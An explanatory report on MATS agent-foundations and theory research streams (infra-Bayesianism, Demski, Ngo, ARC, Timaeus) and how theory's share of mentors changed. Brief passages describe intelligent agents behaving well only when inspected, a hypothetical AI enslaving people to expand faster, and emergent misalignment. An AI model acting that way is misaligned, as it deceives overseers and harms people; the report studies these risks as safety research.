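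In an example that isn't theirs, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in an unknown mix. One bet pays if the ball drawn is red or blue, and another pays if it is green or blue. The second bet wins exactly 2/3 of the time, while the first might win only 1/3 of the time, so the agent chooses the second. Then it learns that the ball isn't blue. The urn might contain no green balls, which would make the second bet worthless. The first still wins at least 1/3 of the time, so the agent now wants to switch. But both bets pay on blue, so switching whenever the ball isn't blue amounts to choosing the first bet from the start. Kosoy and Appel used more general mathematical objects than sets of distributions to get an update rule that avoids such reversals.

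### How the stream ran

According to MATS, the weekly group call lasted an hour. Between calls, scholars could message Kosoy on Slack. She usually replied within a day or two, and sometimes chatted live if time zones allowed. She also gave detailed comments on drafts. The stream resembled supervision of a small group of doctoral students more than it did Wentworth's course of exercises.

Kosoy used her *Learning theoretic agenda reading list* with her scholars. It covers regret bounds, algorithms for reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and some decision theory. She also gave the Winter 2023-24 scholars a series of lectures, and published the recordings in October 2024.

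Scholars usually took an existing idea from the agenda and explained it in more detail, or more rigorously, in an Alignment Forum post. The post might include proofs of basic results that later research would need. Kosoy described this format when planning her own program in 2025, and said its projects would be about as complex as those her MATS scholars had completed. This format suits a ten-week program because the scholar doesn't have to find a promising idea first. But it also means much of the output explains Kosoy's theory without testing whether it's the right one.

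The theory was hard to learn even for mathematicians. Matolcsi had a background in pure mathematics and was Kosoy's scholar for three and a half months. Near the end, he wrote that he hadn't come close to understanding infra-Bayesianism in detail. He added that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the original series of posts. Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, have since added a note to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* advising people not to start there, because its notation is obsolete and they didn't write it for teaching. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, but most of it appeared in 2025, too late for the early scholars.

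### How good are the guarantees?

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* came out of the stream. Its theorems are from Kosoy and the wider literature, but Matolcsi devised the examples he used to find the limits of infra-Bayesian learning.

He first checked whether infra-Bayesianism rules out the agent that takes the bad action while the observations alternate. It doesn't if all the hypotheses are slot machines with ranges of probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent loses 10 points when it sees a 1 and 1 point when it takes the bad action. If Murphy is free to choose every observation, he can show a 1 every time, and the agent loses 10 points per round. If he alternates the observations instead, the agent takes the bad action but loses only 5 + 1 = 6 points per round on average. Murphy has no reason to alternate them, so the agent can have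 this flaw and still have low regret.

Giving the agent broader hypotheses fixes this case. Matolcsi then tried a harder sequence, with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence exactly, so an ordinary learner can have a flaw that appears only on this sequence.

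An infra-Bayesian learner can do better with a partial description, such as "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the others could be anything." Two-thirds of the positions are then free. With the same costs, Murphy has two main options:

| Murphy's choice | Cost of the 1s | Cost of the bad action | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a 1 in every free position | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Show the square-free sequence | 6.08 | 1 | 7.08 |

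Murphy now prefers the trick, so an agent with the flaw would have a regret of about 0.4 per round under this hypothesis. An agent that has learned the hypothesis can't have the flaw, even though the hypothesis leaves most of the sequence unspecified. The main attraction of infra-Bayesianism is that a few rough rules might be enough to protect an agent in a world it can't fully describe.

But the rules still have to explain most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi imagined an agent that has learned only that a hot stove burns its hand. It expects everything else to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops, it decides that Murphy is trying to lure it to the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The coin and the sunshine together are worth more than avoiding a burn, so they can't be a trick. None of its hypotheses fits any longer, so nothing stops it from touching the stove.

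One proposed solution adds a rule that the agent loses no more than some average amount from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi couldn't find a version that worked. If the average covers a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break the rule. If it covers the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of its life testing the rule. He gave the example of a stove that stops burning people and turns things to gold, but only after the agent has spent half its life touching it.

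His other example was a Morse code message, hidden in the agent's observations, promising a large reward if the agent takes the bad action for a while. The reward never comes, but a new message arrives with an apology and another promise. A Bayesian agent with an unfortunate prior can fall for this again and again, and an infra-Bayesian one might too.

Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees were still weak but better than those of ordinary learning theory. It remains unclear how detailed the hypotheses would have to be. If they need to describe nearly everything good that might happen, a limited agent may be unable to hold them, just as it can't hold a full model of the world.

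### Logic and quantum mechanics

Gergely Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, was a scholar in the same Winter 2022-23 cohort and apparently worked with Kosoy. After a research sprint on quantum logic, Szucs co-wrote *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, which appeared in July 2023.

An agent could use logic to build complicated hypotheses out of simple ones. If two hypotheses are sets of distributions, the claim that both are true corresponds to their overlap. But a small change in one set can change the overlap abruptly. For example, if one hypothesis puts a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.7, both can be true if it is exactly 0.5. If the second range starts at 0.501 instead, they contradict each other. That is awkward for an agent that learns from data and can't measure probabilities exactly. Kosoy has said that the result of joining hypotheses with "and" changes smoothly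 for one kind of generalized set, while a narrower kind might allow faster algorithms. She didn't know whether anything could have both advantages.

In February 2024, Szucs published *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Physicalism is the part of Kosoy's agenda that deals with an agent's place in the universe. A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, including which computations the universe runs, whereas AIXI's hypotheses describe the observations the agent receives. The physicalist agent's goals also refer to computations.

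One reason to define goals this way is that an agent's picture of the world can change. Suppose an AI's goals are about people, but it then learns chemistry and replaces "people" in its model with collections of atoms. It may no longer be clear what those goals refer to. If its goals are instead about certain computations, such as those in a human brain, the AI can still look for them in the new model.

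Quantum mechanics poses a similar problem. On some interpretations, a measurement produces many worlds, each with an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that outcome. In a discussion of the post, Yegreg explained that an agent could prepare for the worst of these worlds, but it would then ignore the amplitudes and treat a one-in-a-billion disaster like one with even odds. The usual alternative is to weight each world by its probability, but the answer then depends on how the agent divides reality into worlds and what it assumes they contain. Szucs hoped to avoid this by basing losses on computations, which keep their meaning when the description of reality changes. His approach needs infra-Bayesianism because the agent can't assign exact probabilities to every computation, especially those involving its own source code.

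### A scholar's criticism

MATS linked on the stream's page to *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, which Matolcsi published in February 2023 alongside his technical post. Programs rarely show applicants a former scholar's argument against joining a stream, and the link probably helped them.

Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to an ideal agent for the theory to matter. He compared them to Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents wouldn't have helped a British general predict Napoleon's movements or helped Napoleon's schoolteacher make him peaceful. Kosoy's hope that people will eventually build AI from algorithms they understand partly answers this, since such systems might be closer to the ideal. Matolcsi thought that opaque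 training methods would produce dangerous AI first.

He also found surprisingly few results. The posts had many definitions and some conjectures, but almost no theorems about good properties that infra-Bayesian agents have and AIXI lacks. He didn't blame Kosoy, since the problems were hard and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years. Still, he advised newcomers to spend time on the problems themselves before learning her theory. He came to see choosing the stream because it was the most mathematical option as a mistake, and thought others were making it too.

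His most serious objection was to physicalism. A physicalist agent can't assign a negative value to any computation, a restriction called the monotonicity principle. The worst thing that can happen is therefore worth zero, the same as nothing happening. An agent offered an ice cream in exchange for creating a place of eternal torture would accept, because the ice cream would have positive value and the torture would count as zero. The objection matters for safety because Kosoy had outlined an alignment method based on physicalism in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

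Kosoy agreed this was a serious problem. Her best reply at the time was that the universe is probably finite, so an agent that used part of it for torture would lose the chance to fill that part with something valuable. Matolcsi wasn't convinced, because he thought the agent could still enslave everyone on Earth if this helped it spread through space slightly sooner and create more happiness later. Kosoy didn't claim her arguments were strong enough to justify building such an AI. She thought working out the mathematics would make more progress than further philosophical debate.

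Matolcsi was more positive about Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly perfect predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. People who take one box leave with $1 million, but some standard theories imply that you should take both because the contents are already fixed. Kosoy considers this a case of non-realizability, because you can't fully simulate something that is simulating you.

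In the original theory, infra-Bayesian agents take one box because of the Nirvana trick, which gives an agent infinite reward if it does something the predictor didn't expect. Murphy always chooses the worst case for the agent, so only cases where the prediction is right remain. One reader complained that this was like crossing out the unwanted cases by hand. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory don't need the trick, and that the real test is whether an agent can learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian one provably succeeds in a large class of them.

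The theory has trouble with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects you to take that box alone when you see the money. Someone who would take both boxes never sees the money, so the outcome depends on how they would act in a situation that never happens. Kosoy was inclined to think that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed here, because an agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out should drop the hypothesis and so can't be required to act on it. The reader expected more of a learning agent, but Kosoy suspected that someone could prove that impossible.

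Some of the results Matolcsi wanted have since appeared. In May 2024, Kosoy published her master's thesis on infra-Bayesian slot machines whose payoffs follow a linear rule. Her bound on total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

In April 2025, Appel and Kosoy announced a much more general theory of regret bounds in *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. The theory extends the most general existing one for bandit problems and reinforcement learning to sets of probabilities, though its bounds aren't quite as tight. Their algorithm forms beliefs much as logical induction does about mathematical claims. The same month, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, one of more than 60 posts listed on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. Judging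 by its title, it addresses Matolcsi's main objection, but none of this work answers his doubt about whether real AI systems will resemble the theory's agents.

### After the MATS streams

By late 2023, one of Kosoy's Winter 2022-23 scholars had a long-term position working on the agenda. She didn't name the person, but it was probably Szucs, who was still publishing on physicalism in 2024 and later taught with her. Kosoy had also planned an internship in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war.

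In January 2025, Szucs and others announced an online course in learning theory, the branch of mathematics behind the agenda. Kosoy published the lectures and homework that October. Such a course could help with the shortage of suitable people, since it teaches the background that her MATS stream expected scholars to have already.

Kosoy planned a three-month mentorship program for the summer of 2025, slightly longer than the main phase of MATS. Scholars would have received a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. They would have chosen from a list of projects, including string machines, and the best scholars would have become leading candidates for grants or jobs. Interest was modest, though one reader was waiting to see the online course before deciding. When the funding didn't come through, Kosoy suggested that people apply to PIBBSS, another research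 fellowship, instead.

She became a mentor there herself for the summer of 2026. She again asked for people who wanted to work on the learning-theoretic agenda, in a call for applicants that the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* dates to January 14. Exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship at a group called CORAL, if it had the money.

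## How are the theory streams of 2026 run?

Neither Kosoy nor Wentworth appears on the lists of theory streams that MATS published in 2026. The track now covers much more than agent foundations, including the moral status of AI systems and ways for an AI to prove that its answers are correct.

MATS doubts that scaling up today's experiments will settle some of the hardest alignment questions, so it wants the track to make "durable conceptual progress." A theorem stays true when a new model replaces an old one, but its assumptions may not describe the new model. The progress lasts only if researchers choose assumptions that also fit later models.

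Scholars are expected to finish the program with something concrete, such as a paper, a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result. The intended readers include other theorists, alignment teams at AI companies and academics who do formal work.

### The streams

The streams that MATS listed in May 2026 were probably the summer cohort's, although the page already gave the autumn dates. Most of the streams had changed by November.

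| Subject | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between agents (Demski) | yes | yes |
| Mathematical explanations of neural networks (Alignment Research Center) | yes | yes |
| AI welfare and moral status | yes | yes |
| Singular learning theory (Timaeus) | yes | — |
| Formal security | yes | — |
| Interpretability methods | yes | — |
| Collective human reasoning | yes | — |
| Multi-agent intelligence (Ngo) | — | yes |
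| Simplified models of deep learning | — | yes |
| How networks represent beliefs | — | yes |
| AI reasoning on questions without checkable answers | — | yes |
| Proof systems for AI outputs | — | yes |

In May, Demski's stream was the only one on agent foundations. In November, two out of eight streams were, Demski's and Ngo's, since MATS also lists agent foundations among Ngo's subjects.

Some of the other streams differ a lot from agent foundations. The formal security mentors, for example, wanted programming experience for every project. The AI welfare stream is philosophical, and its scholars study what makes something a moral patient (a being whose interests count for their own sake) and how to tell whether an AI system is one.

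The proof-systems stream is closer to Demski's subject. Its mentors study when an AI can prove that its output is correct, so that nobody has to trust the AI. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check this with one multiplication, but most useful outputs are much harder to check. The mentors mainly develop definitions and proof techniques, but they also test their intuitions on frontier models and on tiny "fruit-fly" models.

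### Demski: trusting an agent

Abram Demski is an independent researcher who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant. According to MATS, he thinks a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it's safe. He wants researchers to keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion, but he doesn't expect a proof without assumptions, which would be impossible.

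Test results are a weak basis for such an argument when the thing being tested is intelligent. A bridge that has held 1,000 test loads will probably hold the next one, but a restaurant that has passed 1,000 inspections may still be dirty on other days if the owner knows when the inspectors come. Demski argues that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately.

He starts with the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself, which is already difficult. One standard way to define self-trust is

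$$P_{\text{today}}(X \mid P_{\text{tomorrow}}(X) = p) = p$$

If you learned that tomorrow you will think rain is 80% likely, you should think so now, provided you expect to know more tomorrow and reason just as well.

This rule fails for some statements about the agent's own beliefs. Let $X$ be "tomorrow I will give $X$ a probability below 50%." If tomorrow's probability is 40%, then $X$ is true, so an agent that learns this today should be certain of $X$. Under the rule, it would be only 40% confident. If tomorrow's probability is 60%, then $X$ is false, but under the rule the agent would be 60% confident in it.

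Logical induction, which Demski would like his scholars to know, avoids the problem by blurring the threshold. The agent trusts its future beliefs when they are clearly above or below some level, but it can't condition on their exact values. Its probability for $X$ then settles so close to 50% that the agent can't predict whether tomorrow's probability will be above or below 50%.

One could describe a person's trust in an AI by replacing tomorrow's probability with the AI's. The person would then also worry that the AI might have different goals or report something it doesn't believe. Demski wants to know what would justify trust when the person and the AI also have limited computing power.

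If the research goes well, he expects it to produce advice for people who build systems like language models. In a more speculative project, he guesses what that advice will be and uses the guesses to suggest machine-learning research now. This could make the work useful sooner, but nobody can derive the guesses from the theory until it exists.

By default, each scholar meets Demski alone for an hour a week and joins a two-hour group meeting, which sometimes includes outside collaborators. Together, these meetings last three times as long as Kosoy's weekly call. Demski explains the current state of his research, the scholars say what interests them, and they aim to settle on topics by the second week.

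### Ngo: merging agents

Richard Ngo gives his scholars even more freedom. According to MATS, he requires only that they try to clearly understand something interesting. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests.

Su Hyeong Lee, a MATS scholar, worked with Ngo and Risi Kondor to study when agents can combine into a larger agent that suits them all. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it prefers the outcomes it considers likely.

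For example, suppose two agents have the distributions below. Merging them with equal weights means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Second agent | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Merged agent | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% |

Each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because the merged agent puts more weight on the outcome they both like. Averaging the two distributions would reduce it to −0.417. The three researchers proved that averaging can never make every member better off, and that no method can when there are only two outcomes.

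Even with three outcomes, the agents need to agree on a lot. If each gave C only 60%, and one split the rest 30–10 and the other 10–30, the same merger would make both worse off.

### ARC: predicting a network without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers want to analyze an AI's neural network directly to estimate how often the AI will do something catastrophic, because testing random inputs is too slow if catastrophes are very rare.

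ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, so the probability of the catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that probability by testing the whole system would take roughly $10^{18}$ samples, but someone who understood the system's structure could test each condition separately, with about three million samples in total.

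The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore needs methods that also detect connections between parts of a network. Mike Winer, one of the mentors, wrote in a post for ARC that the aim is to break a model into pieces that can't conspire against you.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from a system's structure and never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but Winer gives the example of estimating an average score for the numbers below $2^{30}$ (a little over a billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

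Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find 520 evens and 480 odds, a surplus of 40 evens. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked numbers as balancing out unless there is a reason they shouldn't, so it divides 40 by all $2^{30}$ numbers and gets about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero. If the numbers had been heavily tilted toward evens, the mechanistic estimate would have been badly wrong, but ARC believes the tilt would then have an explanation that could be used to correct the estimate.

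ARC's main published success so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would be slower and typically off by about 0.006.

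Deeper in the network, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with summary statistics called cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes longer.

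For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the running times grow like this:

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{ARC's best algorithm: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof covers fixed-depth networks with polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

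These networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. Training adds structure that can make the same estimates fail. Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and giving it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag."

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned as executive director in August 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He thinks it very likely that neural networks' behavior has good explanations, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

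MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* stream lists five mentors, including Winer and Christiano. Scholars work in ARC's Berkeley office and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, though two or three hours isn't unusual. They typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with others or learning about other people's research. Scholars and their mentors choose projects that fit ARC's goals, and most scholars work on several during the program. A scholar might design an estimation algorithm or look for a counterexample to someone else's. A few projects involve experiments or philosophy.

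A physicist who visited ARC for two weeks wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it seemed much like a university computer science lab, where people spent their days arguing at a whiteboard about hard combinatorics problems. The physicist also reported that ARC usually hires people after a ten-week research visit. A MATS project is about as long, and applicants to ARC's stream must be open to joining ARC full-time by September 2027, so the stream probably also serves as a job trial.

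Christiano wrote that ARC's researchers already use "extensive AI assistance" in their technical work. He wanted to hire someone to automate more of it.

George Robinson, who used to work at ARC, leads a stream on the same agenda in London. According to MATS's *George Robinson*, his scholars try a few problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week. He and the five ARC mentors wrote the paper on multilayer perceptrons. ARC has since opened part of this research to everyone through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on the paper's algorithms, and announced at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

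### Timaeus: tracing what a model learned

Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland lead a stream from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. Most of the projects in MATS's description of the stream, *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, combine theory and experiments.

One of their tools is the Bayesian influence function, which estimates how a model's predictions would change if its training data changed. Retraining a large model without each piece of data would be far too expensive. Researchers can instead make many slightly altered copies of the trained model and see which errors rise and fall together. Here is a toy example with three copies:

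| Copy | Error on training text A | Error on training text B | Error on a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The influence of a text is the negative of the covariance between its error and the error on the test question:

$$\text{influence} = -\text{Cov}(\text{training error}, \text{test error})$$

For text A this is about −0.67, so giving A slightly more weight in training should reduce the test error. For text B it is zero. Researchers who want a model to unlearn a dangerous skill could use this method to find the texts that contributed most to that skill.

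A real model may have billions of parameters, so the copies come from a random walk through nearby parameter settings. The estimates are reliable only if the walk visits a representative selection of those settings. MATS mentions a theoretical project to prove when such sampling methods converge. Experimenters would then know when to trust their results. By ARC's standard, the method isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that the unexamined copies resemble the sampled ones.

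Another possible project is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful code starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. A scholar might try to predict how much of the training data has to be harmful before this happens.

Scholars usually join a team with two to four other people, led by one of the mentors. The whole team meets both mentors every week, and each scholar has a one-to-one meeting every other week. Team members also schedule calls to program together or fix bugs. The mentors suggest several projects for scholars to choose from.

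### Contact, choice and results

The three streams differ most in how scholars get help and choose their work:

| | Demski | ARC | Timaeus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone with a mentor | 1 hour a week | at least 1 hour a week, often 2–3 | one meeting every other week |
| Other contact | 2-hour weekly group meeting | shared office with researchers | weekly team meeting, calls and Discord |
| Choice of project | flexible, within Demski's research interests | agreed with a mentor to fit ARC's goals | from several suggestions |
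| Likely product | definitions and theorems about trust | an algorithm, a proof or a counterexample | a proof, an experiment or both |

Over ten weeks, Demski's scholars would get about ten hours alone with him and 20 in the group. ARC's scholars could get 20 or 30 hours with a mentor. Scholars at Timaeus would have about five one-to-one meetings, but they would usually have teammates on the same project.

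Scholars in Demski's stream probably take a bigger risk with their choice of topic than those in the other two. If a topic they settle on in week 2 fails in week 6, they have only a month to find another. At ARC, finding a counterexample to a proposed algorithm is a useful result, and a scholar whose project stalls can often switch to another.

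## How did theory's share of MATS change, and why?

Five of the 17 mentors that SERI announced for Winter 2022-23 worked on agent foundations. A year later only one of 23 did, and the share has stayed small since. Theory more broadly held up better, but the rest of MATS grew much faster. There is little sign that MATS rejected many theorists. The figures fit better with theorists leaving or never applying, while more and more empirical researchers wanted to mentor.

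### Theory mentors by cohort

In the table below, M marks a figure that MATS or SERI published, and C marks a count from rosters and scholars' profiles. The narrow count covers only agent foundations. The broad count adds mentors with largely theoretical streams on deceptive alignment (until Summer 2022), extending goals to new situations, the game theory of cooperation, provable safety or singular learning theory.

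| Cohort | Narrow count | Broad count | All mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, from late 2021 | 0 (C) | 1 (C) | 1 (C) |
| Summer 2022 | 1, or 17% (C) | 3, or 50% (C) | 6 (C) |
| Winter 2022-23 | 5, or 29% (C) | 8, or 47% (C) | 17 (M) |
| Summer 2023 | 2, or 13% (C) | 3, or 20% (C) | 15 (M) |
| Winter 2023-24 | 1, or 4% (C) | 6, or 26% (C) | 23 (M) |
| Summer 2024 | at least 3, or 8% (C) | at least 4, or 10% (C) | about 40 (M) |
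| Winter 2024-25 | 0 or 1 (C) | 6, or 16% (M) | 38 (M) |
| Summer 2025 | unknown | unknown | 57 (M) |
| Winter 2025-26 | unknown | unknown | more than 50 (M) |
| Summer 2026 | 1, or 1% (C) | at least 8, or 8% (C) | 100 planned (M) |
| Autumn 2026 | 1 or 2 streams (C) | 7 or 8 streams (M) | unknown |

Several rows are less certain than they look. The counts for the first two full cohorts use the mentors whom Kidd and colleagues and SERI announced in advance. MATS later counted seven mentors for Summer 2022, and Andrew Critch, one of the five agent foundations mentors for the following winter, may not have taken part. Richard Ngo isn't in that winter's count, although SERI announced him. In the discussion under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described Ngo's role that winter as AI governance and said Ngo took no scholars past the training phase.

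For Winter 2023-24, the table uses the 23 mentors named in the same retrospective. The retrospective also gives a total of 20, which would make the shares 5% and 30%.

For Summer 2024, the roster MATS posted in the spring has 24 names, none in agent foundations. The three in the table come from scholars' profiles, and there may have been others. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) gives the total of 57 for Summer 2025 but doesn't break it down.

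The 2026 rows are based on MATS's May and November lists of theory streams. The November list may be for autumn or for the cohort after it. The seven summer streams had at least eight mentors because a stream can have more than one.

The broad figure for Winter 2024-25 is the least comparable with the others because it is MATS's own count for a track called AI agency. According to *MATS mentor selection*, that track covered cooperative AI, agent foundations, value learning and shard theory. Of the six mentors MATS listed in it, only Michael Cohen was clearly a theorist. Under the standard used for the other rows, the broad count might be as low as one.

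One way around the changing categories is to apply the AI agency label to the earlier rosters too. This brings in shard theory and the experimental side of cooperative AI, and drops provable safety and singular learning theory. The results are approximate, since someone has to decide where each mentor belongs:

| Cohort | Mentors who would fit "AI agency" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022-23 | 10 of 17 | 59% |
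| Summer 2023 | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 4 of 23 | 17% |
| Summer 2024 | at least 7 of about 40 | 18% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 6 of 38 | 16% |

The big drop came between Winter 2022-23 and Winter 2023-24. After that, the wider group's share stayed at about a sixth while its makeup changed. Four or five of the ten mentors in the first row worked on agent foundations, compared with at most one of the six in the last row.

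### What the scholars worked on

The shares differ somewhat when measured by number of scholars. According to Kidd's comments under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, 44% of scholars in Winter 2023-24 worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight or control (supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they can do if they misbehave). Another 8% worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification. The remaining 10% are unaccounted for, though some presumably worked on cooperative AI.

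Eight percent of the 63 scholars, or five people, worked on agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy was the only agent foundations mentor that winter, so the subject's share of scholars was about twice its share of mentors. The 3% working on formal verification would be two people, probably David Dalrymple's scholars.

A single popular mentor can change these percentages a lot. Neel Nanda had ten scholars that winter, more than a third of the interpretability scholars and twice as many as in all of agent foundations.

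Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, featured in 37% of scholars' talks. MATS thought the cohort had too much of it and planned to replace some with evaluations, oversight and control, but didn't mention theory. For Summer 2024, it aimed for 35% interpretability (down nine points), 17% evaluations, and 27% oversight or control (up ten points).

The best data are for Winter 2024-25, the only cohort for which MATS has published the numbers of applicants, mentors and scholars by track. The counts below come from *MATS mentor selection*, and the two ratios are calculated from them. The breakdown covers 86 of the 87 applicants.

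| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight & control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

The AI agency track had 17% of the mentor applicants, 16% of the accepted mentors and 13% of the scholars. The drop from 17% to 16% hardly matters. Six of the track's 15 applicants became mentors, compared with 6.6 at the average acceptance rate. One more would have put the track's acceptance rate above average, at 47%.

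The number of scholars per mentor made more of a difference. Six mentors with the average number of scholars would have had 12 in total, two more than the track got. MATS set these numbers using advisors' recommendations and ratings, how many scholars each mentor wanted, and, for returning mentors, ratings from past scholars and research managers. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them. The figures don't show which of these reasons applied to the agency track, though theorists may prefer to supervise one person at a time.

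The 13% is not directly comparable with the previous winter's 8%, which covers only agent foundations. An "agency" track in Winter 2023-24 would have had between 8% and 18% of the cohort, depending on how many of the unaccounted-for scholars worked on cooperative AI or similar subjects. The 13% is in the middle of that range, so theory's share may not have changed.

### How MATS chose its mentors

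Kidd was in charge of choosing mentors for Summer 2022. He told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him, or who were around the Berkeley office where he worked at the time. He had been a scholar in the pilot and had read a lot of Evan Hubinger's and Paul Christiano's work.

That helps explain why the early rosters had so many theorists. In early 2022, a newcomer to alignment read mainly arguments and conceptual posts, so the people who wrote them were the obvious ones to ask. The high shares at the top of the first table partly reflect what one well-read newcomer admired, so they are a poor baseline for how much theory MATS should have.

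Kidd soon found the method arbitrary. The program had grown from five participants to about 30, then got funding for 60. He worried about founder effects, in which the directions a young field happens to emphasize shape it for years.

By Winter 2023-24, would-be mentors filled in a form, and MATS's executives decided. Rocket and colleagues list what the executives considered:

- how much the research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI
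- what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda
- the "exploration value" of the agenda, including whether it could bring about a paradigm shift
- the person's experience in research and mentoring
- what the person would do without MATS
- how supporting them would shape the wider field

The third consideration helps theorists, whose agendas are often unlikely to succeed but could be very valuable if they do. The last could help them too, because MATS had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers and didn't want to accidentally push the whole field toward one style of research.

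Starting with Winter 2024-25, MATS collected expert opinions on mentors more systematically. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and ended up with 12. The advisors rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10 and suggested how many scholars each should have. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisors, who help pick mentors, who pick scholars.

MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it thought its group of advisors might be biased. For certain neglected areas, it paid special attention to ratings from advisors who specialized in them.

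Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, while six worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Most advisors chose several fields, so these groups overlap. Each application, except one late one, had at least three advisors as reviewers. An agent foundations applicant would therefore have had at least two reviewers from outside the subject.

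Suppose a theorist gets a 9 from the one specialist and 5, 6 and 6 from three other advisors, for an average of 6.5. A control researcher gets 9, 8, 7 and 6 from four people who all know the field, for an average of 7.5. The control researcher gets in, while the theorist depends on MATS's allowance for variety and neglected areas, even though both applicants' highest rating was a 9. The specialist might instead be the theorist's harshest critic, since theorists disagree with each other a lot.

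### Did the advisors favor their own fields?

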